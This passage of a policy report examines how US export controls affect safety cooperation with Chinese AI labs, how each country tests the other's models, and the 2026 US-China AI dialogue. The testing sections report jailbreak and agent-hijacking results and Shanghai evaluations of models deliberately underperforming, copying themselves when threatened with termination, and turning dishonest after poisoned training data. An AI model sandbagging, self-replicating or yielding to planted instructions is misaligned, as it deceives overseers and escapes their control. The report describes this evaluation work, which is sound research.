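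Zhipu replied that its addition to the US entity list had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. The day after the listing, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that it would damage business confidence and cooperation with foreigners. Zhipu had an interest in playing down the effect, and MLex was forecasting, so neither statement is evidence of what later happened to the company's safety work.

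The terms of the listing are a better guide to which of the Seoul promises it affected. Zhipu can still test its own models, set its own thresholds and publish its own framework, since US law doesn't restrict what a Chinese company discloses. BIS could not fairly be blamed for a missing or late framework. The commitments suggest sharing information too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as a company's home government, and the listing doesn't affect Zhipu's ability to share it with Beijing.

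Zhipu's listing is more likely to interfere with the promise to work towards sharing information, because sharing requires other signatories to send information to Zhipu. An American company that discovered a new way to get past a language model's refusals could send a detailed private warning to signatories in Canada or France without a licence if the technology is EAR99. Sending the same warning to Zhipu could be an export to a listed company. Publishing the method would take it outside the EAR but also reveal it to criminals. Huawei's temporary licence of 2019 expressly allowed people to report security flaws to the company, but Zhipu's entry contains no such provision.

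Even a clear fall in Zhipu's contact with Americans after January 2025 would not prove that the listing caused it. Four days after the listing, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which made American officials and companies much more anxious about Chinese AI. A fair comparison would need a Chinese developer that had similar contacts beforehand but that BIS did not list. Such a developer is hard to find because Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

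### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute that became one of the main Chinese hosts for discussion of AI safety. In March 2024 it hosted a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The participants agreed on a set of "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

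BAAI is also reportedly a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as their counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere. The association is a network of existing universities and research institutes, unlike Britain's institute, which is a single government body with its own testing staff. A foreign institute that deals with the association is therefore also dealing with its members.

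BIS added the academy to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, about six weeks after that launch. *Additions to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) gives more specific grounds than those for Zhipu's listing. BIS accused BAAI of acquiring and trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and stated that it had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. As with Zhipu, all items subject to the EAR require a licence, with a presumption of denial.

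BAAI's entry also extends to some products made outside the United States with American technology, as did BIS's 2020 chip rule against Huawei. This matters most for BAAI's supply of computing hardware. The ordinary licence requirement is already strict for conversations about safety, because it covers EAR99 technology.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI described itself as a private non-profit institution, called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", and asked the US government to withdraw it. China's foreign ministry said that the United States was abusing export controls to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025), BAAI also told the state-run newspaper China Daily that the decision was "severely undermining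 openness in AI research and development".

Whether it did depends on the kind of exchange. An American scientist can still speak at an open conference that BAAI organises, because the EAR do not cover what people present at such events. She can also discuss policy with its staff in private, since an opinion on whether governments should ban self-copying AI is not technology. But if she describes an unpublished method for testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer in a closed meeting, she may be making an export to a listed organisation. The standards exemption would apply only if the meeting was working on a standard that its members intended to publish.

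The corridor problem from Newport Beach is more awkward in a scientific dialogue on dangerous capabilities. Telecom engineers could return to the main session and put their argument in a public paper. The scientific dialogue has no equivalent session, and its participants meet in private partly because some of what they know would be harmful to publish. A careful university lawyer might well tell the American to keep to general remarks, which the scientists could have read in each other's papers.

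BIS has not listed the association, so an American institute may send it unpublished EAR99 material under the ordinary rules. But if the sender knows that the association will pass the material to BAAI, BAAI becomes a recipient and the licence requirement applies. The sender could ask the association to keep BAAI out of that part of the work, but the Chinese side might reasonably refuse to let a foreign government's list decide which of its members may attend.

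BAAI has continued to do technical work in China since its listing. SESEC describes an April 2026 workshop at which BAAI was the lead drafter of several Chinese standards for AI chips and computing. Inspur, a computer maker whose subsidiaries BIS had listed in the same notice as BAAI, was another key participant. Chinese standards bodies evidently do not treat a US listing as a reason to exclude an organisation.

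BIS could free BAAI for joint safety research by removing it from the list, which requires a unanimous vote of the committee of US departments. The committee recently removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, in the same rule that listed Zhipu. It did so to support cooperation on energy, including joint research, and BIS said the removals followed a "leader-level commitment" between the US and Indian governments. The precedent is limited because India is a US partner and China is a rival, but it shows that the departments can agree when the President strongly wants a joint project.

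### When half a laboratory belongs to listed companies

Many Chinese laboratories are separate companies in which a listed organisation owns a stake. Until September 2025, BIS applied a company's listing to its branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, which BIS had to list by name. BIS concluded that this made evasion too easy, because a listed company could keep founding new companies that BIS would then have to find and list.

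The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025 and effective the day before, replaced this test with one based on ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends restrictions to any foreign company if one or more listed entities together own at least 50% of it. The bureau took the threshold from the US Treasury's financial sanctions.

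Suppose three organisations set up a laboratory in Shenzhen to test whether AI models can break into computer networks. A listed model developer owns 35%. Its entry, like Zhipu's, requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. A listed camera maker owns 15%. Its entry requires a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. A university that BIS has not listed owns the other 50%. An American institute wants to email the laboratory unpublished test results that are EAR99.

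Under the old test, the institute needs no licence because the laboratory is a separate company that is not on the list. Under the Affiliates Rule, the two listed owners' stakes of 35% and 15% add up to 50%, which meets the threshold. The laboratory then takes on the terms of its most restricted owner, so the institute needs a licence and should expect a refusal. BIS uses the same percentages in its own example and adds that swapping them would not change the result, so the developer's stricter terms would still apply if it owned 15% and the camera maker 35%.

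If the laboratory and a local partner opened a joint testing company in Singapore, each with half the shares, the listed owners' 50% stake in the laboratory would give them an indirect share of only 25% in the new company. The rule would still restrict it, because the stake of an owner that is itself restricted through its owners counts in full towards the 50% threshold. Putting a joint US-Chinese testing centre in a neutral country would therefore not avoid the restrictions if a restricted Chinese laboratory owned half of it.

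The Shenzhen university could end the automatic restriction on the laboratory by buying one more percentage point of its shares, which would reduce the listed owners' stake to 49%. The institute would still have reason for concern, because BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further checks, and the committee could still list the laboratory by name. Exporters must find out who owns the organisations they deal with, and BIS can hold them liable for an honest mistake. If they know that a listed company owns part of a laboratory but can't discover how much, they must determine the size of the stake, find a licence exception or apply for a licence before sending anything.

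The US government suspended the rule after it had been in force for six weeks. The Treasury Secretary, who does not run BIS, announced the suspension in a television interview on 30 October 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025). Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025) described the suspension as the United States keeping a promise from trade talks with China in Kuala Lumpur.

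The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the rule was to return automatically the next day. BIS filed an extension on 5 November 2026, during that year's trade truce, and set a new date of 10 January 2027.

The following table applies these dates to the Shenzhen laboratory, whose owners, staff and research stay the same throughout.

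| Period | State of the Affiliates Rule | Sending the laboratory unpublished EAR99 test results |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 September 2025 | Not yet in force | No licence needed |
| 29 September to 9 November 2025 | In force | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| 10 November 2025 to 10 January 2027 | Suspended | No licence needed |
| After 10 January 2027 | Back in force unless BIS acts again | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

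During the second period, a temporary licence allowed only certain kinds of transactions with affiliates. The laboratory could also have asked BIS to change its owners' entries to exclude it, but approval requires the same unanimous vote as removing an entry.

BIS can list an organisation by name without first consulting anyone outside the government, so there may be little warning. Zhipu was open to ordinary exchange on 15 January 2025 and restricted the next day. Equipment already aboard a ship to Zhipu when the restrictions took effect could still arrive without a new licence within about a month, but an American researcher halfway through a series of technical emails with Zhipu's engineers had no similar period to finish.

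Work with the Shenzhen laboratory on a published standard would have been lawful in all four periods, provided that it stayed within the exempt classes of technology. The exemption covers the results of private model tests only if they serve a standard. A two-year exchange of results that began at the start of September 2025 would have become unlawful without a licence before the end of that month and lawful without one again in November, and the partners would not yet know whether they had to stop in January.

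## How each country tests the other's AI models

US and Chinese organisations already test AI models from the other country without asking permission, although it is still unclear whether an American may send test results to a Chinese laboratory. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST, is mainly responsible for this testing. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, have both published tests that include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

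CAISI has a political task as well as a technical one. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessments of "U.S. and adversary" systems among its duties. It is also supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards in the field. Chinese readers of its reports will have that political task in mind.

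### What CAISI has found

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, under instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with set scoring rules. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

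The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When working as an agent, it was also 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

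CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. This is a fair test for an American agency deciding what software to buy, but no Chinese government expert could endorse a joint standard that included it.

In December 2025, CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it solved only 40.0% of the tasks in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest.

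DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026, and CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. To estimate such gaps, CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a benchmark task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the full table of results. Every 400 points on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which was about eight months old by then.

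In July CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025 under its old name, Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release, with overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it was about level with a newer US model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

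The safety findings for GLM-5.2 were mixed. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI has therefore published both favorable and unfavorable results about a listed Chinese company, which is some reason to take its numbers seriously despite Lutnick's commentary.

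A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 that tested only its hacking ability. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. CAISI's parent agency has since posted an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

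### Public questions and secret ones

DeepSeek's own technical report, published before CAISI's evaluation, reached a different conclusion. It rated V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI responded that DeepSeek had chosen its own tests, whereas CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and had included two whose questions developers could not have trained on.

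The table gives part of CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that report.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 32% (estimate) | 71% |
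| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 79% |

The models are within seven points of each other on the first three benchmarks, but more than thirty points apart on the two unpublished ones. The widest gap in the table is on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which counts against the obvious explanation that DeepSeek's model had seen the public questions in training or that its developers had worked towards them. Much of the difference could instead arise because the hard tasks require many steps, while school mathematics no longer separates good models from very good ones. The table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

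DeepSeek can't settle the matter either, because it can't run PortBench. CAISI has said it will publish a detailed description of the benchmark, but not the questions. Anyone who doubts the 44% figure therefore can't check it and has to rely on CAISI, just as an American who doubts a Chinese laboratory's score on a private test would have to rely on the laboratory.

The split between public and private tests is similar for GLM-5.2. CAISI's scores for mathematics, science and hacking come from public benchmarks. Its results on hijacking, malicious hacking requests and biology questions come from private test sets, as does the PortBench score (42%, against 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8). So outsiders can't repeat most of the findings about safeguards, which matter most for a safety standard.

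Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. When it released GLM-5.3 in August, it published results on two hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which CAISI had used in July. CAISI's report may not have prompted the change, since Z.ai was by then presenting the model as a tool for security work.

### American models in Chinese tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest Chinese tests. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven kinds of risk, from hacking and dangerous biology to models that copy themselves or collude with each other. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests.

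Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven. They tested 13 models, five of them American: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, Gemini-3-Pro and Google's open-weight Gemma. To test hacking, they used Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, and 32 simulated environments of their own, in which it has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The models solved easy and medium challenges quickly but kept failing those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered if their first attempt went wrong.

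Some of the Shanghai tests have no counterpart in CAISI's published reports on Chinese models. The laboratory checked whether models would deliberately underperform on a test to hide their abilities, and whether an agent threatened with termination would copy itself to another machine. It also trained models on data containing some bad examples, and found that a share of 1% to 5% was enough to make them dishonest in unrelated areas. These are central worries for people who fear losing control of AI. CAISI's published tests of Chinese models concentrate on hacking, biology, hijacking and general ability, which fits its instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks".

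Concordia AI runs a monitoring service that uses mostly published benchmarks to score models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In its *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, the GPT and Claude models have consistently low risk scores in all four areas, while scores for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell in three. In tests of 31 kinds of jailbreak, only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance.

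The Chinese result agrees with CAISI's jailbreak tests from the same quarter, which compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5 and Opus 4. The agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because the two organisations used different prompts and a Chinese organisation has no patriotic reason to rank American models first.

Other Chinese rankings give different results. *DeepSight* (2026), a testing toolkit that builds on the Shanghai laboratory's definition of frontier risk, scored 14 models on nine dimensions and put Kimi K2 Thinking first with 74.93, just ahead of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. CAISI had placed the same Kimi model well behind GPT-5. Both results can be right because CAISI measured capability and *DeepSight* measured safety, and a model with weak capabilities can be very safe. A minister who saw only the two rankings, however, would think one of them was wrong.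 The 14 models' overall *DeepSight* scores span only about 13 points, so a small change in how the nine dimensions are combined could reorder the top.

### One benchmark, several scores

Cybench comes closest to allowing a direct comparison, because CAISI, Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory have all used it. CAISI reported scores of 73.5 for GPT-5, 49.5 for gpt-oss and 46.9 for Opus 4. The highest score in Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025 was 40.0.

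Concordia AI reports GPT-5's score on a biology test, but its summary doesn't list which models it ran on Cybench. If GPT-5 was among them, two competent testers got results more than thirty points apart on the same public tasks. If it wasn't, the comparison means little, but Concordia AI would also have had to leave out gpt-oss and Opus 4 to get a maximum score of 40.

A gap that size could arise without anyone cheating. An agent's score depends on its tools, the number of attempts it gets, and how much text it may produce before the tester stops it. In 2026, CAISI allowed its agents a million "weighted tokens" per hacking task and half a million per software-fixing task. It notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other people's, probably for reasons like these. The wording of a question also matters. Z.ai supplies its own prompt for mathematics problems, and CAISI's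 scores for GLM-5.2 dropped by 5 to 10% without it.

Refusals also cause scores to differ. A model that refuses to attack a server scores zero on that task, even if it is capable of the attack. A tester who has persuaded the developer to switch off the model's filters will therefore get a higher score than one using the public service.

A model's score on the same benchmark can differ even between two reports that CAISI worked on. In CAISI's report of July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated six days after that report's release, lists a score of 24% for GLM-5.2. The difference is too small to change the assessment of GLM-5.2, which was far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57%. It gives a rough idea of how closely careful teams can agree when they use a public benchmark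 with a well-documented procedure.

### Why open weights make this easy

CAISI did not need Z.ai's help to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public sharing site, and ran them on rented servers. The Entity List did not prevent this because receiving the weights was not an export. CAISI then published its findings, making them available to Z.ai and everyone else at the same time.

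Other testers also evaluated GLM-5.3. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, the security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

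Britain's results on the earlier model served as a check on CAISI's. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on long ones. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from its weights and did not test Z.ai's own service, which may have additional filters. It warns that results there might differ, especially on safeguards, so GLM-5.2 may be safer on Z.ai's website than in CAISI's tests. CAISI would reply that the rest of the world has to worry about the weights themselves, because anyone can download the model, run it without filters, and remove its tendency to refuse requests. This seems right for an open-weight model. But CAISI tested Opus 4.8 as the public receives it, so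 its comparison of the two models' safeguards reflects the decision to release GLM-5.2's weights as well as the quality of each company's safety training.

### Closed models

A tester from the other country can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, which the developer can change, filter or switch off. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. This policy is similar to the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued later that month, but broader in that it covers companies with any Chinese majority owner, not just a listed one. Because it is Anthropic's own policy, the government's suspension of the Affiliates Rule didn't affect it.

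Chinese testers have used American models despite these limits. Months after Anthropic's announcement, the Shanghai laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Z.ai used GPT-5.6-luna to judge the answers in one of its benchmarks, according to the model card for *GLM-5.3*. But a tester without the developer's cooperation can't ask which version it was given or why a score looks odd, and may lose its account partway through the test.

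Chinese laboratories face a higher barrier when they test American models for the most dangerous abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. CAISI tested the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. A Chinese laboratory that runs the same tests on the public versions will count refusals as failures and is likely to underestimate what the models can do.

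For now, CAISI has less trouble testing Chinese models than Chinese laboratories have testing American ones, but only because the leading Chinese developers have tended to publish their weights. All the Chinese models in the CAISI reports described above were open-weight, or due to become so within days. The Shanghai laboratory could also test two closed Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, CAISI would face much the same obstacles as its Chinese counterparts do. British and American testers had a milder version of this problem with Kimi K3, which they examined before its weights were due for release. They could run only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and their estimate of its hacking ability has a wider margin of error because it rests on a single benchmark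 of 41 tasks.

### Testing side by side

Governments that trust each other can test models together as well as read each other's reports. The international network of AI safety institutes ran its first joint exercise, without China, in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. A later exercise tested AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. In both, the teams were more interested in how much the results depended on the testers than in how well the models scored.

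They started with an easy case, since every team could download the model. Even then, "the same model" needs defining, because testers often run a compressed version of a large model, which stores its numbers less precisely and needs less hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because this appeared to be the version Z.ai offers its users. It then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor its own set-up had degraded performance. That check takes little work, and a joint method could require every team to do it.

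The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. NIST is also taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Chinese testers can read documents like these and adopt whatever they find useful without a licence or an invitation. But they don't take part when teams compare their logs and find out why their numbers differ.

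A shared method would clear up the Cybench discrepancy. If CAISI and Concordia AI had agreed on the tool software, the number of attempts, the token budget and the treatment of refusals, and each had listed the models it ran, readers could tell whether the figures of 73.5 and 40.0 were comparable. Neither would have had to reveal a secret question, because Cybench is public. The agreement would take up a few pages.

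The two countries would find it harder to agree on what the test results are for. CAISI mainly reports how far Chinese models trail American ones. A gap such as "eight months behind" measures the race between the two countries but doesn't show whether DeepSeek V4 is dangerous. Some of the Kimi K3 results come closer to measuring danger. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target machine, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. A joint standard could set a threshold on that scale, such as the number of tasks in which a model takes full control of the target, and it would mean the same thing for Chinese and American models.

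Even if the two countries agreed on a test method, two problems would remain. Either government could still refuse to trust the other's results, as the FCC did with Chinese laboratories that used accepted radio tests. The strongest American models are also closed, so a Chinese tester could follow the agreed procedure exactly and still be measuring a model with its filters on. Only the developers can solve this second problem, by giving the tester special access or by running the agreed test themselves and reporting the score.

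## The US-China AI dialogue of 2026 and the new controls around it

Only a developer can give a foreign tester full access to a closed model, but a government can press its developers to do so. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue where they could discuss such access. That autumn the United States tightened its export controls on AI, and China proposed new ones.

Officials from the two countries had met once before for talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. They published no joint text, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

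### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a consensus on building "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two sides also agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. Former officials told the newspaper that such talks would show Washington China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to say little, even though the US has good reason to attend.

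Early assessments differed. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. By July, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. It added that Chinese commentators thought the Americans wanted the talks for fear of losing their lead.

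Negotiators met in New York from 20 to 23 September to prepare for the visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also handles trade with China, concentrated on setting up a channel for these alerts. AI safety therefore reached the leaders through the same negotiations as tariffs.

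Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also extended the two countries' trade truce by two months, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account, and also covers subjects as varied as coal and Iran. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's three-sentence passage on AI. According to the passage, the two countries had "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to establish a communication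 channel for SI incidents.

The report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the White House account in substance, with small differences. Xinhua reported that the two sides had agreed to establish a dialogue, while the White House wrote that they had already established one. Xinhua also put the next round in November rather than by November.

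The governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, a term Trump dislikes because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's report on the agreement used "AI" throughout. China's commerce ministry was still using the Chinese term for artificial intelligence in October, and in Xinhua's report on the leaders' next meeting, Xi discussed AI and Trump discussed super intelligence.

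Diplomats can work with two names, but people who write a testing standard have to define what they are testing. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. Read literally, a channel for "super intelligence incidents" would therefore exclude a cyberattack carried out with a model that anyone can download today, an exclusion neither side can have intended.

Neither text defines "incident". The American proposal in New York had a rough criterion, a threat to national security, but the fact sheet omits it. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down an American hospital, the channel would seem clearly to apply. It is less clear whether it would apply if a Chinese developer found, while testing an unreleased model, that the model could design a dangerous pathogen. No harm would have occurred yet, and the developer may not want a foreign government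 to know. To decide whether such a finding is reportable, the two governments would need to agree on which test results count as dangerous, which is also the hardest part of an evaluation standard.

Neither text mentions testing or standards, and officials in Washington had set limits on where the dialogue could lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A voluntary test method might be acceptable within those limits, since nobody would have to use it, but a binding threshold for releasing models almost certainly would not. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

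Beijing's public tone was warmer. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported China's reaction two days after the announcement. But the Associated Press found the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement on the whole summit light on details.

### What Bessent expected and what followed

In a speech in New York on 10 November about the coming summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). Of the official statements on the dialogue, this comes closest to the subject of a joint evaluation standard.

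The exchange of best practices that Bessent described is much less than a standard. Each government would explain how it already tests models, without having to change its methods or accept the other's results. American officials could meet Bessent's expectation by handing over documents that NIST has already put on its website, or they could go much further and explain why their hacking scores differ from Chinese ones, which would be useful.

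Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The report does not mention the incident channel, pre-release testing or a session of the dialogue.

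The next day, Bessent claimed a more specific result. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to another Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Xinhua reported no agreement about military decisions, only Xi's general remark on human control. The two countries had earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The new commitment may extend that one to other weapons, but nobody can tell how far without a text.

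Whether the November round took place depends on what the governments meant by a round. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency that wrote the Korea Times report, took the promised exchange to be the Trump-Xi meeting itself. If so, the round took place, because the presidents talked about AI. If the governments meant a meeting of officials with an agenda on risks, neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions one.

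Neither government appears to have published a text on evaluation after Shenzhen. They have publicly agreed only to exchange views and to set up a channel for incidents. One minister expects them to exchange testing methods, but nothing suggests that they have discussed accepting each other's results.

### Renting American chips abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced American AI chips by buying them, if BIS grants a licence, or by renting time on chips in another country's data centre. A US rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing controls on shipping chips. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS normally writes its own. Bessent, who was a leading American voice on the AI dialogue,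 therefore heads a department that helped write the new chip control.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the rule regulates whoever supplies the chips, not the Chinese customer who rents them. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

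BIS defines "significant" as a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H200s.

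Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 500 H200s to a Chinese model developer and 300 to a Chinese games company. Neither customer reaches the threshold alone, but their chips have a combined total processing performance of about 12.6 million, and the threshold appears to apply to the combined figure. The operator can't avoid this by splitting the chips between two buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. If the operator bought its chips for Japanese customers and later gives Chinese customers more than the threshold, the change of use can itself require a licence.

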